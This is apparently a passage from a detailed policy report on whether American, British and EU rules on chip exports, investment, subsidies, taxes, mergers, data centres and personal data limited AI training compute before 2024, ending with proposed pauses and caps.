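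The 2022 rule was even less restrictive inside the United States. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in the same American office. BIS did not apply that principle to its new China licence requirement. It also wrote in 2023 that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership, which suggests that the rule was not meant to limit American developers.

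Export controls may have affected training at home indirectly. If so, they probably made it easier, since chips that Nvidia could not sell in China were available to other customers. They may also have reduced Nvidia's revenue and its budget for designing new chips. Both effects concern the supply of hardware rather than a legal limit on training compute or spending.

### Did the rules cap training in China?

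Before 2024, American export rules restricted the compute available for AI training in China, as BIS intended. The stated aim of the 2022 rule was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for uses contrary to American interests.

Even in China, the controls restricted the supply of chips, and no American rule capped the number of operations a developer could use to train a model. A developer with fewer or slower chips could train for longer. It could also use chips bought before the rules, A800s and H800s bought before November 2023, Chinese-made chips, or smuggled ones. Each of these options had drawbacks in cost, quality or risk, so the controls may well have kept some Chinese models smaller. It is hard to tell how much smaller, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have trained with unlimited A100s.

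Renting chips remotely was the largest legal gap in the controls. A company in Beijing could pay a cloud provider in Singapore or the United States to use a thousand A100s over the internet, without the chips ever entering China. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity as a service was not in itself an export, and a commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers abroad. BIS replied in October 2023 that it was "also concerned" and was still considering how to respond. Biden's order, later that month, called for reports on some of these rentals but did not ban them.

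### Older controls on computers

Governments restricted exports of fast computers long before large language models existed. During the Cold War, Western countries limited the computers their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc, partly because weapons designers used them for simulations. Governments repeatedly raised the performance limits as ordinary computers became faster. In 1999, the Power Mac G4 was fast enough to come under US export restrictions, and Apple advertised that the government classed it as a weapon, but any American could buy one.

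The European Union and the United Kingdom had similar controls in 2022 and 2023. Their lists of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) drew on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate such controls. In 2022 both lists covered digital computers above 29 weighted teraflops, meaning trillions of operations a second on numbers of at least 64 bits, multiplied by a factor for the type of processor. This measure suits weather models and weapons simulations better than AI training, which mostly uses shorter numbers.

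An exporter needed authorisation to send such a computer out of the EU or the UK, though a general licence often covered exports to close allies. A company in the EU or the UK could use the same computer at home without authorisation. Neither the European nor the British list had an equivalent of the American chip test at the time. BIS described its 2022 control as unilateral and said it would replace it with a multilateral control if its partners agreed on one.

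American regulations also contained older and much lower figures. The version that BIS amended in 2022 controlled exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, of computers rated at 0.0128 weighted teraflops or more. An ordinary laptop now exceeds that speed, so a reader who saw the figure out of context might mistake it for a ban on laptops in the United States.

### Country quotas, and their withdrawal

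In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend the chip controls to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, would have left 18 close allies largely unrestricted, kept China and other embargoed countries under a near-total ban, and given each remaining country a quota of chips.

The quota was 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with separate arrangements for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The 18 allies included the UK and ten EU members. The American rule would have capped the chips that the other seventeen EU members, including Poland and Portugal, could import outside those arrangements.

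This would have been much closer to a compute limit on European developers than anything in force before 2024, but it was still a cap on hardware. At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and the rule would not have stopped their owner from starting another run. The rule also used 10²⁶ operations to identify closed models whose weights would need an export licence. A developer could train such a model freely in the United States but might need permission to send its weights abroad.

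Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal rescission took another eighteen months. In the meantime, exporters still had to follow the older controls. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded them that the licence requirement for companies with headquarters in China predated the quota rule and remained in effect.

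The Trump administration also relaxed the controls on direct sales to China. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS reviews applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, case by case instead of presuming denial. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount the seller ships to American customers, so the limit rises as American companies buy more. The exporter must also show that the sales will not take manufacturing capacity away from chips for the United States.

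### Renting chips from abroad in late 2026

BIS addressed the rental gap in November 2026, three years after admitting its concern. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes growing worry that month about Chinese companies renting Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. BIS said in its press release that it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

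BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but generally not when the buyer is an American company. It formally rescinds the quota rule, which BIS says it never enforced.

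The threshold for "significant" computing power is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A provider can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several buildings, because linked data centres count together. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

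The new licence requirement covers chips sent to data centres overseas, not chips bought in the United States and used in a data centre in Texas. A cloud company in Frankfurt now has to consider American export law before it rents a thousand H100s to a customer from Shanghai, but it can rent them to a German developer, or train its own model on them, without asking BIS.

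## Rules on money did not cap training budgets

Developers need money to buy chips, so a government could also have limited AI training by limiting that money. Before 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had no cap on training spending, but some of their rules on subsidies, taxes, investments and mergers affected how much money AI developers had.

| Rule | Whom it restricted | Binding before 2024? | Applied to training at home? | Forbade training above some amount? |
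|---|---|---|---|---|
| US outbound investment rules | Americans investing in Chinese companies | No | No | No |
| EU and UK subsidy law | Governments giving money to companies | Yes | Only where a developer took a subsidy | No |
| US and UK tax rules on research | Companies working out their tax | Yes | Yes | No |
| Merger and investment review | Buyers of companies or large stakes | Yes | Only where a developer was part of such a deal | No |

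The tax rules meet three of the four conditions for a legal limit on training. The outbound investment rules meet fewer, but they are easier to mistake for a cap because they contain a compute figure and a prohibition.

### American money in Chinese AI companies

President Biden signed an order on investment in China on 9 August 2023, almost three months before his order on AI. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14105* (2023), he argued that "countries of concern" were using American investment to develop technology for their armed forces and intelligence services. The order identified only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as such a country. Biden was concerned about the money and also about the management advice, contacts and easier access to further finance that American investors bring.

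Executive Order 14105 set no ceiling on spending and contained no compute figure. It told the Treasury Secretary to write regulations prohibiting some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and requiring Americans to report others. Treasury issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025, according to US Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024). American investors therefore had no duties under the order at the end of 2023.

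The final rule in the Federal Register used training compute to sort investments in AI companies, such as an American venture capital fund buying a stake in a Beijing start-up.

- If the start-up was developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the fund could not invest. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the figure was 10²⁴.
- If the model took more than 10²³ operations but not more than 10²⁵, the fund could invest but had to notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.
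- If the model took less than that, the fund could generally invest without telling anyone.

The rule prohibited investment in AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, however little compute it took to train. Based on compute alone, DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have put its developer in the middle group.

The prohibition applied to the investor, so the Beijing start-up could still raise the same money in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi and train a model of any size. The American fund could invest in a Californian developer instead, and the prohibition would not limit how much compute that developer used.

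The rule also covered Americans who set up operations in China, the one situation in which it could stop an American developer's own training run. From 2025, a developer could not open a subsidiary in Shanghai to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This restriction was based on training compute, but it took effect a year after the period covered here and did not apply to the same run in the United States.

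Investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is lawful, because Treasury does not review deals case by case. When the rule came out, the maximum civil penalty for breaking it was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. Treasury can also force an investor to sell. But the rule exempts publicly traded shares, so Americans can still buy stock in a listed Chinese company that trains large models.

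The US Treasury received about 100 notifications of deals in the rule's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). To estimate the rule's cost, it had assumed that Americans would notify it of as many as 318 deals a year. That figure was a deliberate overestimate, so the shortfall doesn't show that investors were ignoring the rule. Some may have avoided Chinese AI companies altogether.

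Congress wrote the programme into law on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The act also extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela for as long as Nicolás Maduro's government remained in power (Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025)). The 2025 rule remains in effect until Treasury issues the new regulations that these changes require (Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026)).

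Treasury proposed the new regulations on 22 October 2026. They would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). They would also remove the compute thresholds. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to the speed of progress in AI, which makes it hard to identify advanced models using any single figure. Removing the thresholds would make the rule much stricter, because they have exempted investments in small models. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

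Neither the EU nor the UK restricted outbound investment in AI in this way before 2024. The US Treasury noted in its 2024 summary that the European Commission and the British government had only begun to consider whether to do so.

### Limits on what governments may give

The ceilings that EU law sets on research funding apply to public money. Under Article 107 of the EU's main treaty, a member state may not give a company aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member states, unless an exception applies. The aim is to stop governments from outbidding one another to support national champions. A government that wants to give more than the standing exemptions allow must notify the European Commission and wait for its approval.

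The research exemptions in force in late 2023 let a government fund up to 25% of the eligible costs of experimental development, the stage closest to a finished product, and more for smaller companies and some collaborations. Aid above €25 million for one company's part in such a project needed the Commission's individual approval.

Suppose a large French company planned to spend €40 million on training a model, and the work counted as experimental development. At the basic rate, the French government could contribute a quarter of that, or €10 million. If the company raised its budget to €400 million, a quarter would be €100 million, and France would need the Commission's approval to give that much. The company could spend €400 million of its own or its investors' money without anyone's approval.

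State aid law could still have kept a European model smaller than its developer wanted. A start-up with few private investors may depend on public money, and the Commission can order a company to repay unlawful aid with interest, which could bankrupt it. American companies with richer investors would not have had this problem. But the start-up would only be short of money, and it could lawfully train the larger model once it found a private backer.

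In practice the Commission approved large sums for computing. On 5 December 2023, three days before the political agreement on the AI Act, it allowed seven member states to give up to €1.2 billion for research on cloud computing and edge computing, which processes data close to where people use it. It expected the companies to invest about €1.4 billion of their own.

After leaving the EU, Britain replaced the EU's subsidy rules with its own, and the Subsidy Control Act 2022 took full effect on 4 January 2023. A public body that wants to subsidise a company must first judge whether the subsidy serves a public purpose, is proportionate and would change what the company does. In 2023 the public body also had to refer most subsidies above £10 million to a unit of the competition authority for advice, but it did not have to follow that advice. A rival company could challenge a subsidy before a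 tribunal, which could order the recipient to repay it.

The British Act is looser than the EU's system because public bodies mostly assess their own subsidies under it. Like the EU's system, it restricted payments by a council or ministry for a developer's computing, but not a developer's spending of its own money.

### Tax relief in Britain

British tax law encouraged companies to spend more on training compute. Companies could already claim tax relief on research costs such as salaries. For accounting periods starting on or after 1 April 2023, the UK government extended the relief to datasets and cloud computing to "incentivise R&D using modern computational approaches".

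The cloud computing had to contribute directly to solving a scientific or technological problem. If a company also used it for other things, the tax authority would accept a reasonable split, according to guidance from HMRC (2023).

For example, a company might spend £10 million on cloud computing, using 60% for research on training a new model and 40% to answer customers' questions. It could claim relief on £6 million. Under the scheme for large companies, the credit was 20% of the qualifying cost, or £1.2 million. The credit was taxable, so at the 25% rate of corporation tax the company would keep £900,000. If it doubled its research spending, it would keep twice as much.

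Britain has since reformed its research reliefs, but cloud and data costs still qualify, as HMRC's *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual* confirms.

### The American five-year rule

American tax law changed in the opposite direction. Until the end of 2021, companies could deduct research costs from their taxable income in the year they incurred them. The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, starting in 2022, according to the National Science Foundation's summary *Section 174 updates*. The period was fifteen years for research abroad. The rule, in section 174 of the tax code, also covered software development.

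The law treated all of a year's costs as if they arose halfway through the year, so a company could deduct only 10% of them in the first year, half of a full year's share. It could deduct 20% in each of the next four years and the last 10% in the sixth.

A developer with $100 million of annual revenue that spent all of it on domestic research, including training runs, would have owed no federal income tax under the old rule, because it made no profit. This example assumes that all the spending falls under section 174 and that the developer has no other deductions. The table shows its position under the five-year rule, in millions of dollars.

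| Tax year | Research costs | Allowed deduction | Taxable income | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 18.9 |
| 2023 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 14.7 |
| 2024 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10.5 |

Over three years the developer would owe $44.1 million in tax despite having made no profit in the ordinary sense. It would have to borrow the money, raise it from investors or cut its research. A small company might well cut research, so the rule could reduce its training budget, but it would limit spending only in the sense that any tax does.

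The developer could still deduct all of its spending, but over a longer period. By the end of 2024 it would have spent $300 million and deducted $90 million, leaving $210 million to deduct in later years. At a tax rate of 21%, those remaining deductions would save it $44.1 million, the same amount as the extra tax it had paid. The developer therefore lost only the use of that money in the meantime.

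Congress reversed most of the change in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Companies can again deduct domestic research costs immediately for tax years beginning after 2024. They can also deduct any remaining costs from 2022 to 2024 over one or two years, and small businesses could choose to apply the new treatment back to 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). If the developer in the example had enough income in 2025, it could deduct its remaining $210 million that year. At a simple interest rate of 8%, its total loss would be about $7.7 million, or 2.6% of its research spending.

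Levy and Christenson call the change "welcome relief" in *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After the OBBBA* (2025). Companies must still spread their deductions for research abroad (PwC, *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities*, 2025). An American developer therefore has a tax reason to do its research at home, but still faces no legal limit on what it spends in either place.

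### Public money for more computing

While these rules were in force, all three governments were paying for more computing capacity. The table lists their largest relevant commitments before 2024.

| Commitment | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme | 2021 | About €7 billion for 2021–2027 |
| US CHIPS and Science Act, for chip factories and research | August 2022 | About $52.7 billion |
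| UK exascale supercomputer and AI Research Resource | March 2023 | About £900 million |
| European Chips Act | September 2023 | €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030 |
| UK, further computing for AI | November 2023 | £500 million |

The amounts are not comparable. Most of the American money was for factories that make many kinds of chips, including chips for cars, and the European Chips Act figure includes private money that the EU hoped to attract. The British and EuroHPC money paid more directly for computers that researchers could use.

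Some of the support was explicitly for training AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to European start-ups to train their models. Biden's October order, which contained the 10²⁶ reporting threshold, also required the National Science Foundation to start a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing, data and models.

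The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, as part of its AI Research Resource. The machine had 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 40% utilization, it could train a model up to the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 54 days.

When ministers announced these machines in 2023, none of them mentioned a legal limit on the machines' main use, which would have been an odd omission if one had existed. The public spending does not prove that there was no cap, because governments sometimes subsidise an industry and limit it too, as they do with fishing.

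Public bodies face legal limits on their own spending. A US federal agency, for instance, may not spend more than Congress has appropriated, so an agency that trained a model would have to stop when its money ran out. That law covers all of an agency's spending, not just AI training, and it does not bind private developers.

Changes to Britain's public computing budget also left private developers free to train as much as they liked. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of the computing projects it had inherited, including an exascale supercomputer planned for Edinburgh. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a new machine there.

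### Reviewing investments and mergers

Leading developers pay for their largest training runs partly with investment, so a government that can block an investment has some power over training. Britain already had two powers to block investments in 2023.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has applied since January 2022. A buyer must get the government's approval before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, and a deal without that approval is void. The fields include some kinds of AI, such as systems that identify people or control advanced robots. This legally binding licence requirement applied to British AI companies, but it depended on the share of the company that changed hands, whatever the price. A developer could sell a 20% stake for £1 billion without triggering it.

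The other power belonged to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can investigate mergers that may harm competition in Britain. On 8 December 2023 it invited comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, according to the timeline in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

The inquiry concerned the largest source of money for AI training at the time. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more in 2021, and another $10 billion in January 2023. The last investment was 250 times the estimated $40 million cost of GPT-4's final training run. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing and had agreed to build supercomputers for it, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

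The CMA had looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in February 2023 and decided not to investigate. It changed its mind after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft may have played an important part in his return, which suggested it might have gained more control over OpenAI. The CMA feared that Microsoft could then keep its rivals from using OpenAI's models.

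If the CMA had found, after an in-depth investigation, a merger that substantially harmed competition, it could have ordered Microsoft to sell its stake or change the terms of the partnership. That might have cut OpenAI off from its main source of money and chips, at least for a time, and delayed its next model. This was probably the most direct way a British authority could have affected a leading developer's training budget. But the CMA would have been deciding who could control OpenAI and had no power to limit how much it spent. OpenAI could have looked for the same amount from several smaller investors.

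By the end of 2023 the CMA had only asked for comments, and it issued no order afterwards. On 5 March 2025 it decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules. Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, too long ago for the CMA to act on, and it had not gained control since. One reason was that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. In January 2025 Microsoft had loosened its exclusive rights, and OpenAI had joined a $100 billion venture to build data centres with other partners.

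The decision also describes OpenAI as a "capped-profit company". OpenAI set this cap itself, limiting investors' returns to a multiple of what they put in, with anything above that going to its parent nonprofit. OpenAI could still spend as much as it could raise.

The other authorities began looking at these partnerships only after 2023. In January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger law, and in June it concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2024 for a study of such deals. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff counted as a merger, but cleared it because it was unlikely to harm competition substantially.

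## Restrictions on data centres and on personal data

Besides money and chips, an AI developer needs training data and a data centre with a large electricity supply. Before 2024, some European authorities restricted both, and these restrictions had more practical effect on the companies concerned than any rule written for AI. The table lists the main constraints on data centres, none of which mentioned training compute.

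| Constraint | Who imposed it | What it limited | Where a developer could lawfully train the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam pause, 2019–2020 | Two municipalities | New data centres in their area | Existing local data centres, or any other town |
| Irish grid direction, November 2021 | The energy regulator | New grid connections for data centres | Existing Irish data centres, less crowded parts of the grid, or abroad |
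| Dutch order, February 2022 | The housing and planning minister | New sites above a certain size and power | Smaller or existing sites, two exempt municipalities, or abroad |
| West London shortage, from 2022 | Nobody, because the grid was full | New large electricity connections in three boroughs | Existing data centres there, or anywhere with spare power |

### The Dutch ban on very large sites

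The strictest of these measures was an order that Hugo de Jonge, the Dutch housing and planning minister, issued on 16 February 2022. The order, published in the official gazette as *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters* (Staatscourant, 2022), defines a "hyperscale" data centre as one that covers more than 10 hectares and has an electrical capacity of 70 megawatts or more. It barred anyone from converting land or buildings for such a site and required municipalities to put new building applications on hold.

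A company could not avoid the order by splitting a site into smaller buildings, because buildings that worked as a single data centre counted together. But a site had to meet both criteria, so an 80-megawatt data centre on 6 hectares would have fallen outside the order.

De Jonge acted because land was scarce and the governing parties had agreed that these sites used too much of the country's renewable energy for the economic and social value they brought. His reasons had nothing to do with AI. He told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he wanted to allow the sites only near where offshore wind power comes ashore. The order exempted two northern municipalities, Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, which national planning policy already preferred for such sites.

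The order lasted nine months. De Jonge renewed it for another nine from 16 November 2022 (Staatscourant, 2022), and a further order followed in 2023. Meanwhile the government was preparing a permanent rule. In a June 2022 note, the Dutch government (2022) said that municipalities outside the exempt areas would have to exclude new hyperscale sites from their plans, and that the block on permits requested after 16 February 2022 would become permanent.

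The Dutch order was binding law, applied within the Netherlands and took effect before 2024. It did not forbid training above some amount of compute or money, but it met every other condition for a legal limit.

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer had already stopped allowing new data centres for about a year from July 2019 because of their land and electricity use, and then allowed them again in designated areas. Some customers had good reason to want data centres in that location, such as the financial traders mentioned in a paper for the Tweede Kamer, who need connections with as little delay as possible. An AI developer could move elsewhere more easily than a trading firm, because the chips used in a training run need to be close to one another but can be far from the developer's customers.

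### How much training 70 megawatts allows

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling bring the total to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site at the Dutch criterion of 70 megawatts could run 50,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's later threshold, in about six days. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site could run 35,000 H100s and would reach the threshold in a little over eight days.

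Like a limit on FLOP/s, a limit on power does not cap total training compute, because a smaller site can run for longer. On the same assumptions, a 7-megawatt site would reach 10²⁵ operations in about two months, and a site just under 70 megawatts could match Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. The Dutch order would not have covered either site.

The ban would probably not have covered the cluster that trained GPT-4 either. Epoch AI lists 25,000 A100s for GPT-4. Each A100 draws up to 400 watts, so the chips would have needed up to 10 megawatts, or around 20 megawatts if the rest of the site doubled the figure, as assumed for the H100. OpenAI could have housed them in a new Dutch data centre during the ban if it had obtained the usual permits and a grid connection.

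### Dublin and west London

Data centres in Dublin had difficulty getting grid connections. Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), issued a direction on data centre connections on 23 November 2021. It did so after EirGrid, the transmission grid operator, advised it about network constraints and security of supply, according to a ministerial answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). Data centres were already using about 14% of the country's electricity. The CRU considered a formal moratorium but rejected it as contrary to government policy, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

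Instead, the CRU told EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the local networks, to rank applications for grid connections. An earlier answer in the Oireachtas (2022) lists the criteria as location, on-site generation and the ability to reduce demand when asked. A 70-megawatt data centre in Dublin with no generators would rank low on all three. It would have a much better chance of being connected if it had its own power plant and were in a region where the grid is less constrained.

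The direction set no ceiling in megawatts, but it led to an effective pause on new connections around Dublin, which the industry expected to last until 2028. Existing data centres could keep operating and add AI chips up to the limits of their grid connections. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) describes how access to power has reshaped the market. Companies took their projects elsewhere, as we would expect from a restriction on location. The CRU replaced the 2021 direction with a new connection policy in December 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

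Data centres were the main cause of the shortage of grid capacity in west London. They had requested so much power that by 2022 the grid in Hillingdon, Hounslow and Ealing had no room for other large customers. The Greater London Authority explains that network companies allocate connections in the order customers apply. Housing developers who applied later therefore had to wait, and some received connection dates in the 2030s.

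No regulator had decided to impose any restrictions. In its November 2022 update, *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints*, the Greater London Authority said it had no regulatory powers over electricity networks and disputed press reports of a "ban" on new housing. By then the network companies had agreed that developments needing less than 1 megavolt-ampere (roughly a megawatt) could connect without waiting for upgrades to the transmission grid, if the local network had room.

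They introduced this exception mainly to help housing, but a megawatt could still power about 700 H100s, enough to complete a large training run of 10²⁵ operations in around fourteen months. No law would have stopped a company from doing this, though few would want to wait that long when they could rent a larger cluster outside London.

### Reporting energy use

The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive, adopted on 13 September 2023, applies to far smaller sites than the Dutch order. Member states must make data centre owners and operators publish sustainability information if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, according to CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*. That would power about 400 H100s and their servers, which would need two years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

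EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre trade association, groups the figures operators must report into energy and sustainability, computing equipment, and data traffic. The reporting duty applies to a site that draws 500 kilowatts as well as one that draws 500 megawatts, and it sets no maximum on the power either can draw.

The European Commission set out the reporting details in a regulation of March 2024. Operators had until 15 September 2024 to report on 2023, including the energy they used, so no report was due before 2024. Most member states had not written the directive into national law by August 2024. But the Commission's regulation applied directly, so operators without a national reporting duty had to report to the Commission, as Inside Energy & Environment's *New sustainability reporting requirements for data centers in the EU* (2024) explains.

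### Data centres and AI in 2026

New York State has since restricted data centres because of AI. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Hochul presented the pause as a response to AI's demand for computing, which she said threatened to raise electricity bills. It does not cover applications that the state had already accepted as complete (Stanciuc (2026), in *New York freezes new data centres for a year*), or data centres built in other states. A bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul in early December (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

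The EU and the UK have no comparable pause. The European Commission plans minimum performance standards for new and existing data centres, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026). But under a draft leaked in November, the EU would seek more data centres and keep new environmental commitments voluntary, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has proposed a fee and progress deadlines for data centres waiting for a connection, and plans to decide later in 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Demand connections reform* (2026).

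### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the most dramatic action against an AI developer in Europe before 2024. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' personal data and conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT.

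Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list the Garante's grounds:

- OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting and using their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which breached the GDPR's requirement of accuracy.
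- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. People in other countries could still use it, and OpenAI did not have to delete any model. The company had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order, so GPT-4's training was already over.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out what OpenAI had to do to have the order suspended. By the end of April, the company had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, ask Italian users their age, and give people ways to correct their data or object to its use. It also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training models on their data, and rely instead on their consent or on "legitimate interest", a ground that can allow a company to use data without asking first. OpenAI had longer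 to run an information campaign and produce a plan for stricter age checks.

These terms allowed OpenAI to keep training on Italians' data without asking each person, if it could justify a legitimate interest and let people object. ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023).

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly because the company had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before starting. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. It held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish authority, which had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, after the company set up a subsidiary in Ireland. The court decided the case on jurisdiction, so its judgment does not establish that the training was lawful.

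### Could a data protection order stop a training run?

A data protection authority could probably stop a training run, at least for a time. The GDPR lets authorities ban the processing of personal data, which includes training on text about identifiable people. A dataset copied from much of the public web contains information about millions of Italians, and a developer would struggle to find and remove it all. If an authority banned the use of that information, the developer might have to halt the run while it rebuilt its dataset. The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, so its regulator has a similar power.

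Ireland's Data Protection Commission has gone further than the Garante did in restricting training itself. In June 2024, after talks with the commission, Meta agreed to pause its plans to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and technical safeguards, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, and X agreed to stop permanently.

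These were real restrictions on training, but they depended on whose data the companies used and applied to models of any size.

A ban on some data could still reduce the compute used to train a model. Removing a tenth of Llama 3.1's training text, for example, would have cut its compute from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta could legally have made up the difference by adding other text, training on the remaining text more than once, or giving the model more parameters.

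The Irish cases also did not stop either company from training large models. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, while its pause on European posts was still in effect. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, ten months after X settled its case.

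## Caps, pauses and licences that were proposed and not enacted

In 2023 some researchers, campaigners and company heads asked governments to limit the size of AI models, which the restrictions on data centres and personal data were not meant to do. Their proposals ranged from a six-month pause to a permanent worldwide ceiling on training compute. Several would have met all four conditions for a legal limit if a government had enacted them before 2024, but no government did.

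### The pause letter and a falling ceiling

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI trained its own models.

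The letter gave no number of operations, and "powerful" could refer to compute, test scores or something else, so a government imposing the moratorium would have had to choose a measure. If it had chosen compute, it would have needed an estimate, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's estimate would have set a temporary cap of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have prevented Google from training Gemini Ultra until the cap expired.

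The signatories also endorsed a suggestion from OpenAI that leading developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and said that point had come. Such a limit would have been looser than a cap. If developers had agreed to no more than double the largest run each year, starting from GPT-4, their largest run in 2025 could have used 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a sixth of the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that year.

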